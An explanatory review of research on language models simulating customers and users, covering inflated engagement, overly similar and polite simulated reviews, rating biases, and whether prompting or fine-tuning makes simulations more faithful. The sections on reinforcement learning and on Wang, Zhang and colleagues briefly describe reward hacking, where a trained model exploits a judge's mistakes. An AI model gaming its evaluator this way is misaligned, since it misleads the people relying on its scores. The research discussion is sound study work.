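To measure excess activity, the researchers compared how often real and simulated users took an action, such as liking a video, when they had the chance. Real users did so less than 10% of the time, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40 to 60%. The human annotators made a similar mistake. On videos, 43% of the actions they predicted were correct, and they caught 64% of the actions that users really took, so they predicted about one and a half times as many actions as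 there were (64/43). Some of the excess may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting rare actions rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

For sameness, the researchers described each user's behaviour with 19 numbers, such as the rates at which they liked or shared things. They then compared two distances:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average distance between parts of one user's history}}{\text{average distance between different users}}.$$

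A ratio near 1 means that users differ from their own past behaviour about as much as they differ from strangers. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones. A high ratio could also mean that each simulated user behaves inconsistently, so it doesn't prove on its own that the users are too similar. The models also ran at a low temperature of 0.1, which reduces variety.

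The politeness test used customer service conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each message as negative, neutral or positive. Real customers often wrote angry messages, while simulated customers' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The simulated customers also scored higher on all five features of polite language the researchers measured, including hedging and avoiding blame. They favoured phrases like "May I ask", while real customers wrote "Fake", "Broken" and "Hurry up". The true gap may be wider, because the researchers had removed hateful and violent messages from the real data.

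### Customers who lose interest

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) tested whether simulated customers refuse to buy as often as real ones. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

At several points in a conversation, a model received the parent's profile and the conversation so far, and generated the parent's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4). The table shows results for 374 conversations, with Claude generating the simulated messages.

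| Stage of the message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" On average, the simulation placed non-buyers 0.40 steps too close to buying and buyers only 0.09 steps too close. A DeepSeek model produced almost the same errors. The share of non-buyers who were about to buy stayed at 4.3%, so the simulation didn't invent purchases. But it would mislead a company testing sales tactics, because after a sales pitch, 75% of simulated parents seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

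Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This cut the average error from +0.24 to −0.04 steps. But the model now made buyers too reluctant (−0.19) and still made non-buyers slightly too keen (+0.10), so the gap between the two groups hardly changed. Chen concludes that prompting can't fix the problem, because the model can't identify who should lose interest.

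That conclusion seems too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some gap. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One is about to leave and the other is about to pay, but nothing in the text shows which. A perfect simulator would have to give both the same mix of replies, which would be too keen for the first parent and too reluctant for the second. The errors had this pattern after the new instruction. The original excess of interest was a real bias, and the instruction largely fixed it. The remaining gap may mostly reflect information missing from the conversations.

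### Three hundred reviews of the same book

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* compares 300 generated reviews with 300 real Goodreads reviews for each of ten books. Models rated the books and wrote the reviews either with no information about the reader or as 300 different invented personas. The table shows average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, and the average sentiment of the reviews on a scale from −1 to 1.

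| Source | Rating, no persona | Rating, personas | Sentiment, no persona | Sentiment, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.07 (0.57) | 3.48 (0.70) | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.11 (0.35) | 3.58 (0.69) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.16 (0.41) | 3.64 (0.76) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 3.11 (0.73) | 3.21 (0.74) | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.40 (0.86) | 3.02 (0.98) | 0.45 | 0.26 |

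The real reviews averaged 3.52 stars, with a standard deviation of 1.30 and an average sentiment score of 0.03. Without personas, three of the five models rated the books too high, while Gemini 2.5 and the smallest OLMo model rated them too low. The review text was too positive in every case, even when the rating was too low. With personas, Gemini 2.5 gave half a star less than real readers but still wrote warmer reviews. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating with personas was almost exactly right, but its sentiment was far too high, so a researcher who checked only the stars would have missed the overly positive text.

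All the simulated ratings also varied less than the real ones. The researchers then grouped similar sentences from real reviews into topics and counted how many of those topics appeared in the generated reviews. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of them with personas, while GPT-4.1 mini covered only 66%. The researchers also sorted whole reviews into five groups by the combination of topics they discussed. Real reviews of a book fell into an average of 4.9 of the five groups, but Gemini's fell into only 1.6 and GPT-4.1 mini's into 2.5. Gemini could therefore cover nearly all the topics that real readers raise, but it combined them in much the same way each time.

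### When the ratings err downward or towards the middle

In RetailSim, the simulated shop from *What Makes a Sale?*, simulated Amazon ratings were also too low, averaging 3.96 stars with Qwen3-235B and 3.86 with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4.20 for real ratings. The Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the real one, was 0.25 for Qwen and 0.34 for DeepSeek. These distances are almost the same as the differences in the averages, so nearly all of the mismatch was a downward shift. The personas may have contributed, since they included both picky and easygoing buyers in a mix that may not match real reviewers.

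*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' ratings of short Instagram videos with those of 673 people. The people rated how arousing, dramatic and novel the videos were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the models received the same videos and a profile of each person. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings were too low, averaging 2.66 against 3.51 for people. Qwen 3 Omni's ratings clustered too closely around the midpoint of the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for people. This is only indirect evidence about reviews, because finding a video dramatic isn't the same as liking it.

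Whether simulated star ratings come out too high or too low seems to depend on the model, the prompt and how much people really liked the items. A model that rates most things at around four stars will overrate books that average 3.5 and underrate products that average 4.2. This would explain the first three rows of the book table and both RetailSim results, but not Gemini's low ratings or the 85 five-star reviews. When asked for a number, the simulated customers in the Colgate-Palmolive study gave ratings too close to the middle of the scale. The text of simulated reviews is more consistently skewed towards warmth and politeness.

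### How much sameness to expect

Even the best possible predictions vary less than real ratings when the model knows little about each person. Suppose readers' ratings of the detective novel have a mean $\mu$ of 3.5 stars and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.3. Each reader's profile gives a signal $z$ about how much they will like it, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and correlates $r$ with the real ratings. The model predicts $\hat{y} = \mu + b\sigma z$, where $b$ controls how much the predictions vary. The expected squared error is

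$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{y})^2\big] = \sigma^2\,(1 - 2br + b^2),$$

which is smallest when $b = r$. The best predictions therefore have a standard deviation of only $r\sigma$, and their squared error is $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$.

With $r = 0.2$, about the average correlation for the mega-study's twins, the best predictions for the novel have a standard deviation of 0.26 stars, one fifth that of the real ratings. If a reader's signal is one standard deviation above average, the model should predict 3.76 stars, not 4.8.

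The model could instead draw a random rating from the distribution of ratings given the signal. This adds variance of $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$, which restores the full spread of 1.3 stars. But the random part is unrelated to the reader's actual reasons, so the expected squared error doubles to $2\sigma^2(1-r^2)$. The model could also stretch the best predictions until they vary as much as real ratings, by setting $b = 1$.

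| Method, with $r = 0.2$ | Standard deviation | Correlation with real ratings | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average for everyone | 0 | undefined | 1.30 |
| Best single prediction | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Stretched prediction | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.64 |
| Random draw | 1.30 | 0.04 | 1.80 |

A recommender predicting one customer's rating should use the best single prediction, even though its simulated customers will look too alike. A publisher who wants to see the range of likely reactions needs random draws instead, most of which will be wrong for the individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows that too much variation can also hurt when researchers combine simulated answers with a small human survey to estimate an average. The estimate can be less precise than one from the survey alone, unless the researchers give the simulated answers less weight.

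Qwen 3 Omni's video ratings had a correlation of 0.24 with people's ratings. At that correlation, the best predictions would have varied 24% as much as the real ratings, but Qwen's varied 57% as much. Its ratings were therefore too varied to be the best predictions of individuals' ratings, though still too alike to simulate a crowd. The book reviews are a clearer failure because the models were supposed to produce 300 different opinions rather than 300 best guesses.

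This calculation doesn't explain why simulations are too favourable, since the best predictions have the same average as the real ratings. But if a model always gives the most likely star value, its ratings can be both too alike and too favourable. Most of the beauty product customers gave five stars, so this might explain some of the 85 five-star reviews even if the model has no tendency to flatter. Picking the most likely answer can't explain the excess activity in OmniBehavior, because real users act less than 10% of the time and the most likely answer is usually no action.

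### Which causes have researchers tested?

Researchers have directly tested two of the common explanations, that models are trained to be agreeable assistants and that one trait in a persona affects other traits. The evidence on two others, a shortage of negative reviews and a lack of real experience, is indirect.

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to be a helpful assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared Llama 2 7B before and after this second step. Each version invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. On a scale from −1 to 1, the base model's reviews ranged in sentiment from −0.75 to 0.97, while nearly all of the assistant's were close to 1. The product doesn't exist, so there were no real reviews to show which version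 was more accurate.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compared generated reviews of 742 Goodreads books with ten real reviews of each book. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, the books' average scores covered the whole range for the real reviews, but were mostly above 0.85 for reviews by the assistant version of Llama 2 13B. The researchers compared this version with the base version and concluded that assistant training was the likely cause.

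Llama 2 is an old model, but newer studies also find that this training reduces variety. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), it appears to make models better at estimating how opinions are distributed but worse at producing varied answers. It isn't yet clear which part of the training causes this. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was slightly closer to real users than the assistant version (a divergence of 0.557 versus 0.609), but the comparison covered only one writing task. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained to imitate users wrote more like real people when that training started from a base model.

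Assistant training is therefore a well-supported cause of sameness in simulated reviews, and it probably makes their text warmer too. It can't explain the direction of every rating error, because Gemini is also an assistant and rated both books and videos too low. Liang Chen argues that the same training keeps simulated customers interested, but didn't test a base model.

A shortage of negative reviews in the training data is a weaker explanation. If real reviews are mostly positive, a model that reproduced them faithfully would be no more positive than real customers. Llama 2's base and assistant versions also shared their original training data, yet the base model wrote plenty of negative reviews. A shortage could still matter for simulating customers who lose interest, since people who walk away often write nothing. To test this properly, researchers would need to train otherwise identical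 models on data with different shares of negative reviews.

Lack of experience with the item could also be a cause. A model hasn't sat through the dull middle of a novel, and its information about the book may come mainly from a description written to sell it. RetailSim's simulated buyers could read real reviews of each product, yet their ratings were too low. The study had no version without those reviews, so we can't tell whether they caused the shift. In the study by Shrestha and colleagues, the models received the videos themselves, with sound, and mostly described them coherently. They still misjudged people's ratings, so giving a model access to the item doesn't solve the problem on its own.

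*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the last explanation by changing one trait at a time in two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Both describe a user's tastes separately from the user's activity level, which is supposed to affect only how long someone browses. The researchers gave simulated users 20 recommended items, four to a page, with the least suitable items last. They then raised the activity level of low-activity users without changing their tastes.

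| Simulated users' satisfaction with film recommendations | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec, half of the items suitable | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| SimUSER, half of the items suitable | 4.85 | 7.12 |
| Agent4Rec, one item in ten suitable | 3.06 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER, one item in ten suitable | 3.89 | 6.03 |

The more active users also chose films that matched their tastes less well. Changing other traits had much smaller effects. Raising Agent4Rec's conformity trait, which describes how closely a user follows other people's ratings, increased satisfaction only from 3.74 to 3.86. A developer could therefore make a poor recommender look good just by simulating more active users.

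Real users show the opposite pattern. More active people gave lower average ratings on MovieLens (a Kendall's tau of −0.37) and very slightly lower ones for Amazon CDs (−0.07). These correlations compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person browsed more. But the experiment shows that an instruction about browsing can change how much a simulated user likes things. It tested two simulators, both using GPT-4o mini, so the effect may be smaller in newer models.

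### Can better prompts fix it?

The invented personas in the book comparison lowered the average rating of four of the five models. This helped the three that had been too generous, but it lowered Gemini 2.5's average from 3.40 to 3.02 stars, further from the real one. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 made much less difference. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating rose only from 4.07 to 4.09, although its reviews covered more topics. Personas also widened the spread of every model's ratings, but it stayed narrower than that of the real ratings. Since the personas didn't describe the real reviewers, these gains apply to the ratings as a group, not to the simulation of any individual reviewer.

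Giving a model information about real people doesn't guarantee variety either. In *PRISM-X*, the simulated users had less varied conversations than the participants they were based on. They tended to discuss familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the participants raised topics like abortion.

Shrestha and colleagues added three examples of real people's ratings to the prompt. Agreement with individuals rose from 0.14 to 0.23 for Gemini and from 0.14 to 0.19 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each other at 0.29. Telling the models to reason step by step spread out Qwen's ratings but lowered both models' average ratings, and Gemini's agreement fell to 0.07.

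Kim and colleagues gave each simulated user an explicit personal standard to stop the user's activity level from affecting their taste. They calculated how often the user's five favourite categories appeared in the user's past choices, then labelled each page of recommendations as above, near or below that level. They prompted the model to judge the page before considering how active the user was, and to leave after two poor pages in a row. Highly active users then browsed fewer poor pages, and their satisfaction scores rose less.

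The researchers also trained a recommender on the simulated choices and tested it on real ones. With Agent4Rec's low-activity users, the share of tests in which the real item ranked in the top five rose from 39.2% to 40.8% for films and from 46.2% to 48.1% for CDs. With SimUSER's low-activity users, the share fell from 40.3% to 39.3% for films but rose from 43.9% to 46.8% for CDs. The method clearly makes simulated users leave sooner when recommendations are poor, though fixed rules are partly responsible, and there is only modest evidence that it captures people's tastes better.

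Researchers can also have a model improve the prompt automatically. Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, did this over three rounds for simulated film reviewers. They measured the variety of sentiment with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of reviews that are negative, neutral or positive. Entropy is 0 if every review has the same sentiment and 1.58 if the three are equally common. Real reviews scored 1.277 and the improved prompt 1.274, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0 with ordinary prompts.

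The near-perfect match is less impressive than it looks. The improved prompt ran on Llama 3.3 70B, which already scored 1.363 before any changes, so most of the advantage over the GPT models came from using a different model. The researchers had also told the system to aim for an entropy between 1.2 and 1.5. Entropy also doesn't depend on which sentiment is which. If 70% of real reviews were positive and 10% negative, a simulation that reversed those figures would get the same score.

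## Does training on real behaviour make simulations more faithful?

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it might fix tendencies that prompting only partly corrects, such as politeness. Researchers have trained models on real reviews, ratings, clicks and purchases, mostly in one of two ways.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the reader's real review of the detective novel more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a profile $u$, an item $x$ and a real review with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimises

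$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid u, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The formula gives no special weight to the words that express the opinion. A model can lower $L$ by learning the reader's punctuation and favourite phrases, even if it never predicts the complaint about luck.

In reinforcement learning, a judge scores several reviews that the model writes for the same case. In GRPO, a common version, review $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

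$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If four reviews score 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, their weights are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1, so the model moves towards the first and away from the others. This can reward the right opinion in any wording, but the model may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

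### HumanLM

A single score may not show which parts of a review the model got right. One draft might match our reader's disappointment but attribute it to the dialogue, while another correctly mentions luck but sounds delighted. If both score 0.5, the model gets no signal about which part of each to keep. Wu and colleagues therefore trained HumanLM to state the person's likely reaction in separate parts.

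HumanLM divides a person's reaction into six "state dimensions": stance, emotion, values, beliefs, goals and communication (how someone structures what they say). For emotion, the model might write "irritated that the plot relies on chance". GPT-5 mini compares several such statements with the real review and scores each from 0 to 1, and the scores are used as rewards. The same training also gives rewards for whole reviews. At test time, HumanLM first reasons about the person's reaction and then writes the review.

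The book data contain 40,136 reviews by the 209 Amazon customers. Wu and colleagues sorted the books by date, trained on the earlier ones and tested on later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out one to three key points in each real review, scored how well the simulated review covered them, and deducted marks for unsupported content. Scores are out of 100, and all the models in the table started from Qwen3-8B.

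| Method | Books, match with the real review | Average match, six datasets | Books, match on the six states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.6 | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 12.8 | 8.4 | 29.0 |
| Imitation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Imitation with machine-written reasoning | 13.4 | 8.6 | 27.1 |
| Reward for the whole response | 13.3 | 10.3 | 26.0 |
| Reward for the whole response, reasons first | 12.8 | 10.4 | 29.4 |
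| HumanLM | 18.5 | 13.2 | 29.5 |

On books, HumanLM scored 18.5, which was 36% higher than the untrained model, and no other training method beat the untrained model. That is still a low score. The judge's instructions define 10 to 30 on a single key point as a "very weak reflection".

Training the model to imitate people made it worse on five of the six datasets. The exception was chat messages, but even there another imitation-trained model, UserLM, scored 2.5, compared with 3.9 for untrained Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues found that imitation-trained models copied people's tone well but wrote too much and often took the opposite view to the person they were imitating. They conclude that learning someone's wording doesn't teach a model what that person thinks.

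Imitation may also lead to a low match because a perfect imitator would produce random draws from everything the person might write, and these match the individual less well than a single best guess, as with star ratings. A low match therefore doesn't prove that imitation taught the model less about people. Rewarding a match favours safe guesses, which could make simulated reviewers more alike. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

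The paper's explanation for HumanLM's success is also less convincing for books than for the other datasets. HumanLM matched the real reviews much better than the model with a reward for the whole response and reasoning (18.5 against 12.8), but its average state score was almost the same. It did better on values and slightly better on stance, but worse on emotion. Something else, perhaps fewer unsupported claims, probably explains much of the gap in how well the two models matched the reviews.

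Every customer in the book test also appears in the training data, with an average of roughly 170 reviews each. The model may have learned these particular people's tastes, or just the way frequent Amazon reviewers tend to write. The benchmark has no test with swapped profiles to distinguish between these possibilities.

The judges for training and testing came from different companies but used similar criteria. Gemini 3 Pro, a third judge, ranked the models in the same order on political comments. The better evidence is the study in which 111 new participants compared simulated replies with their own, although HumanLM's lead there was modest and the replies were about family disputes.

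### People the model hasn't seen

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared two rewards on people who were absent from training. One, adapted from HumanLM, scored how well a message covered the real user's points, without separate scores for emotion or stance. The other, their own, rewarded messages that a judge couldn't tell from the real ones.

Both rewards improved the match with real messages over imitation alone. The improvement carried over to people the model hadn't trained on, with the match for 100 users from a separate dataset rising from 17.9% to 31.3% with the first reward and 31.9% with the second.

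Reward hacking occurred in early experiments, where the judge rated some generated messages as more human than the real ones. The researchers then stopped giving extra reward for scores above 5 on the judge's seven-point scale. They also used a Qwen model as the judge in training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in testing, though a different judge model can still share the first one's biases. Claude rated Reddit comments from the model trained with the second reward as more human-like than those from the model trained with the first, but human readers mistook the two kinds for real comments about equally often (50% and 52%).

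### Fine-tuning for star ratings

Researchers can evaluate rating predictions without a judge by comparing them directly with the real stars. Tan, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on eight categories of Amazon products. They first condensed up to 15 reviews by each user, and up to 15 of each item, into a short description of that user or item. The fine-tuned model received these descriptions, along with up to 32 past ratings by the user and up to 32 of the item, and output a numerical rating.

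The table compares it with a larger prompted model and with RGCL, an older neural recommender.

| Method | Films and TV, MAE | Films and TV, RMSE | Video games, MAE | Video games, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, prompted | 0.793 | 1.322 | 0.842 | 1.339 |
| RGCL | 0.734 | 0.996 | 0.791 | 1.045 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned for absolute error | 0.661 | 1.079 | 0.715 | 1.146 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned for squared error | 0.753 | 1.008 | 0.797 | 1.050 |

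Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting, as it did in the 2023 comparison by Kang and colleagues. The model fine-tuned for absolute error also had a lower mean absolute error (MAE) than the older recommenders in all eight categories. But the version fine-tuned for squared error had a higher MAE than RGCL in all eight, and an older method still had the lowest squared error in seven.

RGCL was probably trained to minimise squared error, as such recommenders usually are. If so, the language model had a lower MAE because it was trained to minimise absolute error, not because it modelled users better. A fair comparison would train RGCL to minimise absolute error too.

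The fine-tuned model also made little use of the review text. Removing the text, or shuffling it among users and items, hardly changed the model's accuracy, so it must have relied mainly on the numerical ratings. The study has no user-average baseline, so it doesn't show how much the model learned beyond how high or low each person tends to rate.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues split the reviews at random, so tested users generally had other ratings in the training data, some possibly later than the hidden one. The results still suggest that the model is useful for simulating people with short histories, since its lead in MAE was generally largest for users with five or fewer ratings in training.

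### Learning from what shoppers do

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 31,865 real online shopping sessions containing 230,965 actions. Models had to produce the shopper's next action, such as a search or a click on a particular product. Prompted models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, reached 11.86% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B reached 17.26% after fine-tuning on real actions paired with machine-written reasons for them.

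That is a relative gain of nearly 50%, but the model still got about five in six actions wrong. An exact match is a strict test, because a shopper could reasonably click on any of several similar products. Errors also build up over a session. If each prediction were independently right 17% of the time, the chance of getting three in a row right would be about 0.5%.

Bougie and colleagues trained AlignUSER in two steps. The model first learned to predict the page that follows each action. It then proposed three alternatives to what the person did, explained why the person's choice was better, and trained on these explanations together with the real choice. For films, the alternatives were different star ratings.

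AlignUSER exactly predicted 51.5% of next actions in OPeRA, a set of shopping sessions with survey data about each shopper, compared with 21.5% for prompted GPT-4.1. Without the explanations, it still reached 37.3%, so both steps seem to help. The test data came from a later period than the training data, but may include some of the same shoppers.

Some of AlignUSER's other results call for caution. In one test, it had to identify which of 20 items a user had interacted with. When the user had interacted with only one item in ten, its accuracy on films was 71%, although always answering "no" would have scored 90%. The precision (84%) and recall (43%) in the same test imply an accuracy of about 93%, so these figures can't all be right.

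AlignUSER's rating errors may also be very low because the model could copy the answers. Each simulated page of recommendations shows the user's own past rating of an item "when available", and an average rating otherwise. Bougie and colleagues don't say whether they removed the ratings the model had to predict from these pages.

### Learning from choices

*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict which item a person chose from a list. For each choice, a strong model and a weak model each wrote ten possible explanations of how the person decided. The researchers kept cases where the weak model was much less certain than the strong one, and discarded those where the strong model never predicted the real choice. They then trained a small model, first to imitate an explanation that led to the right choice, and then to prefer it to one that led to a wrong choice.

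The held-out test used lists of five items, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | News, lists people really saw | Seven other domains, constructed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, untrained | 28.7% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on random choices without explanations | 25.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, full method (UserMirrorer) | 34.0% | 55.0% |

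The full method beat a model ten times its size, but most of the gain on constructed lists came simply from training on real choices. Those lists may also make the task too easy. Wei and colleagues built them by mixing the real choice with random items, recommender suggestions and items similar to the person's past choices. They built the training lists the same way, so the model could have learned clues that identify the real item, such as its popularity. The news result is more trustworthy, and the gain there was 14 percentage points, compared with 32 on the constructed lists.

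In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the excess of likes, clicks and other positive actions that they had found in simulations of Kuaishou users on their benchmark, OmniBehavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on 9,881 examples of reasoning written by a larger model. The reasoning had five steps: who the user is, what state they are in, whether the content suits them, whether they are deciding deliberately or on impulse, and what they will do. The researchers kept only reasoning that ended in what the user actually did. The training data came from 200 Kuaishou users who don't appear in the benchmark.

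| Training of Qwen3-8B | OmniBehavior score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| Real outcomes only | 31.6 |
| Outcomes with free-form reasoning | 34.3 |
| Outcomes with reasoning by Lu and colleagues' method | 37.9 |
| OmniSimulator | 41.4 |

The trained model predicted positive actions less often, which brought it closer to real users. That alone could be a lesson about the average user, because a model can learn that people rarely press "like" without learning who will. The F1 score helps to separate the two. It combines precision, the share of predicted actions that really happened, with recall, the share of real actions that the model caught. If people act in a share $p$ of cases and a model predicts action at random in a share $q$, its precision is $p$ and its recall is $q$, so

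$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}.$$

If people act 10% of the time ($p = 0.1$), always predicting action gives an F1 of 18 out of 100, while predicting action at random 10% of the time gives 10. Simply predicting fewer actions would therefore lower the score. OmniSimulator's F1 rose from 17 to 30 for videos and from 23 to 41 for adverts, so it must have become better at predicting when people act. But it may have learned which videos are popular or which actions are common, rather than what each person likes. Its F1 for shopping decisions barely changed (27 to 29).

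For customer service messages, the score rose from 41 to 53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored these messages but played no part in training, so training could not have fitted the model to this judge's scoring. The gains also appeared for new people, but only on the same app and during the same three months. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method works on other platforms or in later periods.

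### Whose behaviour does the model learn?

*Customer-R1* criticises earlier shopping simulators for learning how shoppers behave in general. Its method gives the model each shopper's persona and rewards it for predicting that person's next action.

However, adding a persona doesn't ensure that a model uses it. On OPeRA, Bougie and colleagues found that removing the persona from the prompt changed GPT-4.1's accuracy from 21.5% to 22.1% and didn't change the accuracy of two other prompted models. For AlignUSER, they reported only that removing the persona lowered the human-likeness scores GPT-4o gave the model, which doesn't show whether the persona had helped it predict anyone's actions.

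Filtering the training data may also push a model towards average behaviour. A choice that the strong model never predicts could be an accidental click, but it could also be the most personal choice in the data. If our reader hates horror but buys one horror novel because a friend wrote it, both UserMirrorer and OmniSimulator would probably discard that purchase. The remaining examples would make people look more predictable than they are.

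Most of the reasons in the training data are also guesses, written by a model that already knows what the person bought. Its explanation can be convincing and still have nothing to do with why they bought it. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that imitating these machine-written reasons can improve predictions only up to a point, and turns to reinforcement learning. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains on conversations in which people reported their own reasons for sending each message. People can misjudge their own motives, but they know relevant facts that a model may not, such as whether a friend wrote the novel they bought.

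To measure how much training helps a model simulate individuals, researchers could repeat the OmniBehavior study's swap of users' histories before and after training. If accuracy rose when the model was given the user's own history but not when it was given a stranger's, the model would have become better at using the user's history. If accuracy rose equally in both cases, the model would mainly have learned about users in general.
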